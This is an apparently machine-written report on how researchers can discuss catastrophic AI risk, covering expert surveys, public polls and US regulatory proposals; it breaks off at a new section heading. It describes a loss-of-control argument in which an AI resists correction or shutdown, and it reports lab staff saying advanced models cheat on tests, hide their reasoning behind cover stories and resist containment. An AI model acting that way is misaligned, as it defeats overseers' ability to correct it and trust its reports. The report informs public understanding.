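# What AI researchers should say when members of the public ask about catastrophic risk

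## What is being asked, and how far do experts agree?

Relatives, strangers and audiences often ask people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) whether the technology could end in disaster. The setting is usually ordinary, such as a family dinner where someone learns what a cousin does for a living and asks, half joking, whether AI is going to kill us all. The cousin may train models at a company, teach machine learning at a university or study how AI systems fail, and may think the danger is large, small or silly. Whatever the cousin's job or view, the question is hard to answer because experts disagree widely and there is no series of past cases from which to work out the odds.

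The question also contains several others, and an answer to one can miss the rest entirely. Someone who asks whether a catastrophe is possible needs an account of how software could come to kill people in large numbers. Someone who asks how likely it is, or how soon it could happen, needs a probability for a particular outcome by a particular date. A parent who asks whether their family will be safe probably cares more about the next fifteen years than about 2100, and may be as worried about jobs as about death. Someone who asks why researchers build AI at all wants a justification, which no forecast can supply, and someone who asks what they can do wants remedies. Expert opinion is relevant mainly to possibility, likelihood and timing, and experts disagree much less about whether a catastrophe is possible than about how likely it is or when it might happen.

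### The terms

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a society or the world, such as mass death or a permanent loss of control over AI systems. Existential risk is the narrower chance of harm that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A plague that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but most of humanity would survive and could recover. Writers on AI often fail to distinguish the two. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds this confusion on both sides of the debate and proposes reserving "existential" for extinction. Many philosophers use the word more broadly, to include a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia.

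P(doom) is an informal term for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI leads to such an outcome. The number means little unless the person specifies the outcome and the period. Even allowing for that, estimates vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% and the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, that the probability is effectively zero.

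Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that performs about as well as a human across a wide range of tasks, and superintelligence means one that outperforms humans at nearly every kind of thinking.

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which experts cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities that go into it. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain can check such forecasts against thousands of earlier days, but there are no earlier superintelligences to check against. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* points out that AI experts, however well they know the systems, have no track record on this sort of prediction, which makes it hard to tell whose probabilities to trust.

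### The routes to catastrophe

Swoboda and colleagues sort the scenarios in the literature into two routes. One route, which covers misuse and accidents, does not require AI to be smarter than its users. Some people already know how to make chemical and biological weapons, but the skill is scarce, and AI could make it more common. When researchers repurposed a drug-discovery system to design toxic molecules, it generated thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known agent. Language models could pass expert knowledge to people who lack it, and falling prices for made-to-order genes are bringing the materials within reach of small groups.

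The other route is loss of control. The argument for it starts with the difficulty of specifying exactly what we want, as when King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Whatever final goal a system has, it will be more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on, gathers resources and keeps the goal unchanged. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. A system able to improve its own design might then become far more capable in a short time. When people notice that it is not doing what they meant and try to correct it or shut it down, it has a reason to resist. If by then it plans and persuades much better than they do, they will be unable to stop it.

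People can dispute every step, and someone who strongly doubts one of them will reach a low estimate even if they accept the rest.

### Surveys of researchers

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from October 2023. The group wrote to researchers who had published the year before at six leading AI venues. The invitation was vague about the topic and offered $50 for taking part. It reached 18,459 working addresses and drew 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

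Respondents had to assume that someone eventually builds machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then assign probabilities to outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. Each respondent also received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The last column below comes from the peer-reviewed version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025).

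| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such machines turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" in the long run | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
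| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

A median of 5% means that about half the respondents gave at least that much and about half gave no more. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Headlines in early January 2024 left out this spread and reported that researchers gave AI a 5% chance of wiping out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts, which is a poor summary. The answers also don't divide people neatly into optimists and pessimists, since about 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those people still put 5% or more on extremely bad ones. AI Impacts ran another wave of the survey in 2024, but Grace's *FAQ*, an October 2025 post on the survey's methods, still listed the results as coming soon.

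A survey from University College London (UCL) seems at first to contradict all this. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) analyses 4,260 of the replies. The survey asked what single thing about AI worried people most. The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand, and only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. In the same survey, 87% thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks.

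The 3% that O'Donovan and colleagues present as a corrective to talk of extinction isn't a probability of extinction. A researcher can put 5% on extinction and still name misinformation as the biggest worry, because misinformation is already here. The answer categories are also ambiguous. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some form of misuse or careless use, but few specified the use, so some may have meant engineered plagues. Even so, adding every answer about alignment, control and disempowerment to the ones about existential risk gives at most 8.4%, so few AI researchers name this subject as their top worry unprompted.

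Experts also differ on which other risks worry them most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, 272 experts could each choose, from a list of 24, the three risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%.

Field studied why experts disagree. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and heard from 111, about two thirds of them academics. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They believed that future systems will have no goals of their own, that anyone can switch off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Across the whole sample, 35%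 agreed that an off switch would always be available, 43% that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 77% that technical researchers should concern themselves with such risks. Many of those who think the risks are overstated therefore still think researchers should concern themselves with them.

The least worried respondents in Field's survey also knew the least about the arguments for worry. Some 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. Field infers that explaining the concepts would help communication, but the causation could also run the other way, since people who are already alarmed have more reason to study the arguments. Safety researchers, the group that matters most here, made up only 9% of the sample, or about ten people, and most of them came through a single fellowship in Cambridge.

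*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, provides newer figures, from May and June 2026. The institute regularly polls a panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It defines a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1% and 10%. For a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the median expert gives 62% by 2050. The panel disagrees partly about what would happen between smaller disasters and a catastrophe, with some forecasters expecting the smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before any event reaches the 10%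 threshold.

### The case for doubt

Few sceptics call disaster impossible. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* is a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, three computer scientists in Montreal and a vice president of Google. They accept that misuse of AI could cause massive death and that a flawed system in charge of nuclear weapons would be dangerous. But they consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely, largely for physical reasons. They argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would presumably want to keep people alive. That would change only if machines ran the whole economy, from mines to chip factories. Because robotics advances much more slowly than software, they expect this to take a long time and to give people a chance to step in at each stage.

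The essay's second argument is that governments and researchers have limited attention, and whatever they give to extinction they cannot give to surveillance, disinformation or workers who lose their jobs. Swoboda and colleagues examine a popular version of this argument, which holds that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by feeding hype and investment. They find no evidence that it feeds either. The success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and more money could fund work on both present and future problems. Their reply doesn't refute the point about limited attention, but that point concerns what to work on and doesn't answer someone who asks whether AI will kill us all.

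The argument from checkpoints is a direct answer to the question. Its weakness is that it assumes people will recognise a checkpoint when they reach it and be willing to stop there.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, disputes a different step in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, a response to staff of the AI company Anthropic who had said publicly that their technology might kill everyone. He traces the danger to a particular kind of AI agent. An agent, as he describes it, is ordinary software that prompts a language model for its next action, carries out the reply and repeats. Millions of programmers use such agents without incident. The dangerous ones have hacking tools, run on models without safeguards, face few limits on what they may execute and work for days unsupervised. Newport does not believe these agents can become superintelligent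 on their own, because the abilities of language models are too uneven, but he expects them to do serious harm and argues that people should stop building them.

This usefully corrects vague talk of "AI" turning on people, but the claim about capability is less secure. A simple loop can do a great deal if the model inside it is strong enough, and an unreleased Anthropic model has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to do for more than 150 years. A model that helped with such a proof could still have uneven abilities, but the proof makes it harder to assume a low limit on what models can do.

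### What lab staff think of their strongest models

Employees of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, have seen systems that no outside respondent has. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios that November. The sources said that many employees of the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that internal tests had shown that those models were difficult or even impossible to contain. Two technical problems recur in the account. First, training by trial and error rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating on them. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning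 or produce a cover story.

Some of the staff consider the problem fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

Two dozen unnamed sources cannot show what share of the staff hold these views, and people with fears have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. The details still matter for the Noema essay's argument, because a checkpoint doesn't protect anyone if the system being checked can disguise what it is doing.

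### Why the numbers differ

Much of the spread comes from whom the pollsters asked. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite a 2022 study that put the same question to AI experts and to superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* reports much higher answers from an audience at Harvard to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event began, the median answer lay between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, so its answers don't represent any wider group.

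The wording of a question matters about as much. In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate was 10% for extinction or disempowerment through a loss of human control, but 5% for the same outcome through AI advances of any kind. The first figure should not be higher than the second, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to that outcome. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's estimates are inconsistent. Grace, Stewart and colleagues cite another study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Those who first saw the odds of other rare events gave far lower estimates.

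UCL reports a response rate of 7.6% for the survey, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Grace gives 4%, which matches the share whose answers the team analysed. With rates this low, worried people may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts addresses this concern fairly well by pointing out that respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. This supports the survey as a picture of what researchers think, but it doesn't show that they are right. O'Donovan and colleagues object to the whole exercise for that reason, arguing that it treats researchers as though they had privileged access to the future.

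The surveys have also aged. In 2023 the AI Impacts respondents expected it to take about 27 years for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem as important as the Riemann hypothesis. Mills reports the proof three years later. That error doesn't show whether the estimates of extinction are too high or too low, but the speed of progress is relevant to them. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel rates catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely after rapid progress as after slow progress, so by its own estimates each sign of rapid progress should move a person from the 2% towards the 10%. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts had already raised their expectations of AI's impact over the preceding nine months.

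### One researcher's number and the field's

A researcher who is asked about catastrophic risk can give a personal estimate and describe the range of views in the field. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, a treaty proposal, collects several such estimates: Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, spoke in 2023 of a 20% chance of catastrophe, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Views across the field vary widely. The largest survey to ask for a probability of extinction found medians of 5% or 10%, and between a third and a half of respondents answered 10% or more. Some distinguished people put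 the probability near zero.

A researcher's own estimate of the risk is separate from the median estimate among researchers. Someone who has thought hard and arrived at one in a thousand has no duty to adopt the median, but their disagreement does not change what the median is. A sceptic can truthfully tell a cousin that extinction looks very unlikely, and a worried researcher can truthfully say that the risk looks serious, while both add that many colleagues disagree. An answer may convey the researcher's own view, the views of colleagues, or both, provided the listener can tell which is which.

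## How worried is the public already, and does worry become demand for oversight?

Most Americans already worry that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey published on 30 September, 38% of adults were very concerned about this and 35% were somewhat concerned, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. A researcher who gets the question at a family dinner is therefore probably talking to someone who is already worried and wants to know what to make of it.

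Other polls that month found similar worry. Politico and the polling firm Public First questioned Americans from 13 to 15 September, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives this figure as about two thirds. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that the public wants to slow the technology down but not stop it. All three polls followed a run of public warnings from people in the AI industry, so they may have measured worry near a peak.

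Some headlines exaggerated what people told pollsters. The technology site Futurism headlined its article on the Politico poll *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), but people can see a moderate risk in something without being terrified of it, as most drivers do.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, provides a baseline from the calmer period before the September warnings. The center surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. Since 1,241 people answered both times, it could track changes in individuals as well as in the whole sample. The survey asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years, but not about extinction. In the spring, 41.9% expected a negative effect, compared with 39.5% in the summer, a change well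 within the margin of error.

People who worry about AI often have in mind human misuse or harm to privacy, children and jobs, rather than a rogue machine. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. In the Annenberg surveys, 69% expected AI to be bad for privacy, 61% for children's safety online and 58% for jobs, though 57% expected it to be good for medical research. AI researchers ranked their concerns similarly in the University College London survey, where malicious use was the most common worry.

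Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He also mentioned *The Terminator* and said he could do nothing to control where AI goes. An answer only about killer robots would not address his main concern.

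### How the wording moves the answer

Pollsters have asked Americans in several ways about AI ending humanity, and the share who seem alarmed ranges from about three quarters to about one in twenty-five. In 2023, the polling company YouGov asked how concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In October 2025, it asked for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a poll by the magazine The Argument on whether AI was likely to drive humanity extinct.

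Some polls have people choose among possible causes of human extinction. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let respondents pick up to three likely causes from a list. A 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had them choose only the most likely one.

| What the question asked | Who asked, when and whom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026, US adults | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
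| Size of the risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico/Public First, September 2026, Americans | 63% at least moderate |
| Likelihood that AI destroys humanity | YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025, 1,770 adults | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Concern that AI ends the human race | YouGov, 2023, 20,810 adults | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Likelihood that humanity goes extinct because of AI | The Argument, 29 May to 3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | 27% likely |
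| Up to three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025, 1,128 adult citizens | 16% included AI |
| Single likeliest cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, 2023, Americans | about 4% chose AI |

Worry has grown since 2023, but that can't explain most of this spread. The Argument polled seven months after Yahoo News but got about half the figure. It sampled registered voters, while YouGov had sampled all adults, and "go extinct" is a narrower outcome than "destroy humanity", which some people will take to include a ruined world with survivors. We can't tell how much each difference contributed, because nobody has asked the same people both questions.

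How concerned people are depends on both how likely something seems and how bad it would be. A parent who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can truthfully answer "very concerned", since the loss would be total. Quinnipiac's wording also makes it easier to agree, because it asks about future systems that could potentially threaten survival, and hardly anyone can rule that out. The 73% is good evidence that people take the possibility seriously, but not that they expect it to happen.

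Asking people to choose from a list of threats lowers the figure for AI, because someone quite worried about AI but more worried about three other threats isn't counted. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change with 34%, a pandemic with 26% and an asteroid with 22%. AI got 16%, level with volcanoes and tsunamis. The list also included a zombie apocalypse, which 3% chose, so a result as small as Rethink Priorities' 4% may include a fair number of joke answers and misclicks.

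The choice of question can change which party looks more worried. When YouGov let people pick three items from a list, 18% of Republicans picked AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. But 56% of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left Democrats fewer picks for anything else. Democrats now appear more worried when polls ask about AI alone.

Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier survey in which it asked Americans to estimate the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. When AI Impacts asked AI researchers about a slightly broader outcome, the median answers were 5% or 10%. A researcher who expects "about 5%" to shock a listener may be giving a lower number than the listener had in mind.

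Conditions attached to a survey question also affect how its answers should be interpreted. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that campaigns on AI risk, found that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies develop it without proper safeguards. The result helps show how people rate safeguards, but it doesn't measure how likely they think harm is given the safeguards they expect. "Significant harm" could also mean much less than extinction.

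People can therefore cite real polls to show either that most Americans fear extinction or that few do. A researcher who tells an audience what the public thinks should give the poll question along with the percentage.

### Who has become more worried

Since 2023 liberals have become more worried that AI will end humanity, while conservatives are about as worried as they were. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the share who were concerned in 2023 at 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%.

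Other questions show the same gap. In a YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September, reported in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Ortutay and Sanders report on a survey of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran from 24 to 28 September. About three quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

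These polls don't show why. One plausible reason is that President Trump has argued against slowing AI development, saying it would give China an advantage, and people often adopt the views of a leader they already support when an issue is unfamiliar. That would explain why conservatives' views didn't shift as the news grew more alarming. It would also mean that the gap could narrow if Trump changed his position.

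Concern has not risen steadily from one poll to the next. YouGov reported an increase in concern about extinction after March 2025. In early 2026, it asked a different question, about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41% of respondents were concerned. The figure was similar, at 43%, among people who had worked in the technology industry.

The pattern by age is less clear. The AP-NORC poll found people under 30 more concerned than people over 60 about the pace of AI. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported the opposite from an earlier poll, in which voters aged 65 and over were more likely to say things were moving too fast. But Fox asked about the use of AI, while AP-NORC asked about its development. Young people may also have become more concerned between the two polls. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in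 the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a survey from 22 to 28 June, found that their concern was still rising, as was their worry about jobs.

### Outside the United States

British and American answers look similar when the questions are similar. In December 2025 YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity, close to the 73% Quinnipiac found among Americans with a question that also used "could". In 2016, only 5% of Britons included AI when asked to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. YouGov (2023) reported a ten-point rise after ChatGPT had made the technology familiar and senior figures in the field had warned of extinction.

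The Office for National Statistics (2026) surveyed adults in Great Britain from 3 to 28 June and found that 38% thought AI brought more risks than benefits, while 13% thought the reverse. When asked about important issues facing the country, 88% named the cost of living, 78% the National Health Service and 70% the economy. AI was not among the top three, even though respondents could name several issues.

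Concern is lower in much of the rest of the world, at least about AI in daily life. When Pew polled 25 countries in the spring of 2025, the median share who felt more concerned than excited was 34%. The share was about half in the United States and 16% in South Korea. Researchers speaking outside the United States should not assume that their audience is as concerned as Americans are.

### What people want done

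More Americans want greater oversight of AI than fear extinction from it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% said companies developing AI should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, while 9% were against. In the same poll, 91% thought it important for the country to set guardrails. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share wanted the government to protect workers.

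Broad phrases like "guardrails" are easy to support because they mention no tradeoffs, and few people will tell an interviewer that they are against safety. Support shrinks as the question becomes more specific. In the summer Annenberg survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, rather than too much or about the right amount. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do next, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. About three quarters of the public therefore wants companies to slow down or stop, but most of those people don't want a halt, as CBS News also found.

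The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours tighter regulation, has published many polls that ask people to choose between two options. In one from the summer of 2023, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development down and 8% preferred to speed it up. An advocacy group can get a striking result this way without making anything up, because leaving out "carry on as now" pushes mildly uneasy people to choose "slow down". Attaching a sentence of argument to each option can push them further.

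Independent pollsters have found results similar enough to make the institute's figure believable. When AP-NORC gave people a middle option, 64% still thought AI was developing too fast, while 27% were content with the pace and 8% found it too slow. Fox News gave registered voters a starker choice in December 2025 (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Eight in ten preferred careful development to manage potential risks. Only two in ten preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China, although competition with China is the main argument in Washington against slowing down.

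Demand for regulation doesn't seem to depend on pessimism about AI either. In the Annenberg sample, 29% of people who used AI many times a month or almost daily expected it to have a bad effect on the country, compared with 54% of people who never used it. Yet 63% of the heavy users thought the government had done too little, not far below the 71% of non-users. In the summer wave, 58% of Republicans also wanted more regulation than the government had provided, though fewer than half of conservatives worry about extinction. Much of the public can apparently support safety standards while thinking catastrophe very unlikely, and researchers can do the same without contradicting themselves.

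People agree much less about who should regulate AI. In the spring Annenberg wave, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15% the states, while 33% weren't sure. The Fox News poll on the use of AI found that 63% of voters lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate it properly. About four in ten people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on the subject, so those among them who want oversight have no obvious way to vote for it. Only about half of each party's own supporters thought their party was better equipped. The Washington Times (2026) reports much the same distrust of both parties from an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, 57% of whom thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

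### Why worry may not reach the ballot

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things that decide a person's vote or action, and it can be low even when the person says the issue is very worrying. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. Exactly a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI.

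Those figures imply that the voters who rank AI as a leading issue and the voters who expect it to end humanity are mostly different people. If 27% expect extinction and 25% expect it without ranking AI highly, only about 2% both expect it and rank AI highly. The other 4% who put AI in their top two issues don't think extinction is likely. Roughly two thirds of the voters who rank AI highly therefore have some other reason, and jobs are the obvious candidate. Rounding could shift these numbers by a point, which is a lot when only 6% of voters rank AI that highly.

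"Don't care" is also too strong. A voter who may name only two issues has to leave out nearly everything, including things that would upset them badly. Rent due every month is more pressing than extinction at some unknown date. Many people also feel, like Theusch, that they can do nothing about AI, and they have little reason to base a vote on something no candidate seems able to change. The Argument also polled before the September warnings, so the 6% may have risen since.

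Local fights over data centers show how quickly AI can become a political issue when people can see it. Between the two Annenberg waves, opposition to new data centers in respondents' own area rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. Among Republicans, opposition rose from 39% to 54%. Over the same four months, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. A data center has a specific location, so residents can object at a planning meeting and vote against a councillor. Ortutay and Sanders report that by October data centers had become prominent in major midterm races.

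The Argument found a similar pattern on jobs. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. If this holds generally, people demand action on AI mainly where they have begun to feel its effects. Demand for action on extinction risk may then be weak, because people can't feel the effects of extinction in advance.

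### When governments follow opinion

*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) examined 357 substantial shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy changed afterwards, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time, and more often on salient issues. *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (Burstein, 2003) reviewed later research and also concluded that opinion has a substantial influence on policy, and that this influence grows with salience.

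Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) is less encouraging. It compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with polls on whether the public supported them. Even when about 80% of people favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. After controlling for what affluent people and organised interest groups wanted, the paper found that the average citizen's wishes made almost no difference. Critics reply that affluent and average citizens agree on most questions, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes had the effect. That objection doesn't affect the 43% figure, which only measures how often popular changes were adopted. On that record, the 86% support for safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll does not guarantee a law.

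Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that on technical subjects voters ignore, politicians depend on companies for expertise and lose no votes by giving them what they want. Companies lose much of that advantage once voters start paying attention, because a politician can then lose a seat over the issue. AI regulation is usually the kind of technical subject that voters ignore, and the firms that would have to obey the rules understand the systems better than anyone in government does.

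Gun control in the United States is a familiar example of broad public support failing to produce a law. After a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, polls found that about nine in ten Americans favoured background checks on all gun buyers. The following April, a bill to extend the checks won 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. The minority who opposed it cared more, had an organisation behind them and were more likely to vote on that issue alone. AI is an easier case in one respect, because no comparable mass of voters opposes safety standards, but AI companies and their investors have a great deal of money at stake.

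### Where the federal proposals stood in December 2026

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

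The proposals differ in how much they would require of companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, even as revised, sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to go into effect.

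A more drastic bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. It is closer to the view of the 30% in Quinnipiac's poll who wanted to stop than to the view of the 47% who wanted to slow down.

The White House moved faster than Congress, but it relied on voluntary commitments from the companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. This was part of a set of commitments they signed in late September, when the polls showed the most worry. Public worry may have moved the government, but the timing fits equally well with the government reacting to the same warnings that had worried the public. The commitments are also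 weaker than the requirement that 86% said they wanted.

### What an event could change

So far the record supports the claim that public worry leads to little legislation when people don't consider the issue a high priority. Fox found in 2023 that a majority doubted the federal government's ability to regulate AI. Large majorities have since wanted development to slow, but Congress has not yet passed any of the main bills. A few years is a short time for legislation on a new subject, though, and some bills stall for much longer before an event gets them passed.

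Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a standard work on how issues reach governments, calls such moments policy windows. A window opens when a problem has wide attention, a worked-out proposal is ready, and politicians have reason to act. It usually closes soon. On this view, broad but shallow support still matters, because a politician who acts during the window can expect most voters to approve, and opponents have few people to rally.

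Drug regulation in the United States is a good example. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years trying to tighten control of the drug industry, but by the summer of 1962 his bill looked likely to fail. Then Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold mostly abroad, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress passed a strengthened bill that October, and companies have since had to prove that a new drug works before they can sell it. That requirement had little to do with the disaster, since thalidomide was an effective sedative and a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration had already kept it off the American market on safety grounds. The bill passed because it was already before Congress when the public became alarmed, though it no longer included the measures against high prices that Kefauver had begun with.

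Jain makes a similar argument about AI, using abortion as an analogy. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights nationally, polls showed that overturning it would be unpopular but gave little indication of how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022. In the same discussion, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI salient. Jain added that anyone who claims to know the political implications is lying, and that caution applies to analogies too, including the one with abortion.

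Even when there is a chance to pass a law, supporters who haven't thought about the policy can't say much about its details. The Argument found that voters would back a universal basic income if AI caused widespread harm, but its editor, Jerusalem Demsas, pointed out that nobody had told them whether that meant $15,000 a year or $50,000. "Independent safety standards" is just as vague. It could mean inspectors who could block a release or a form that the company fills in about itself, and most of the 86% have probably never had to choose. In the rush after a disaster, whoever has a draft ready will largely make that choice. Similarly, when Congress did pass a gun law after another school shooting in 2022, it was much narrower than the universal background checks most people wanted.

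The two claims are compatible, since one describes ordinary years and the other the weeks after a shock. With most technologies, a society can learn from disasters and survive, despite the suffering they cause. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect the same with AI. That depends on a smaller disaster coming first, people recognising its cause, and there still being time to act. If the first unmistakable failure were also the catastrophe, public support would come too late to help. This is the best reason to care whether worried people come to treat the risk as a priority beforehand.

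## Do researchers' words change what people believe?

On 8 September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. His post on X had more than 150 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). Similar warnings from better-known people had never spread as widely. September 2026 is therefore the obvious month to look for evidence that researchers' words change what the public believes, although a great deal else was happening in AI at the same time.

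### The week of 8 September

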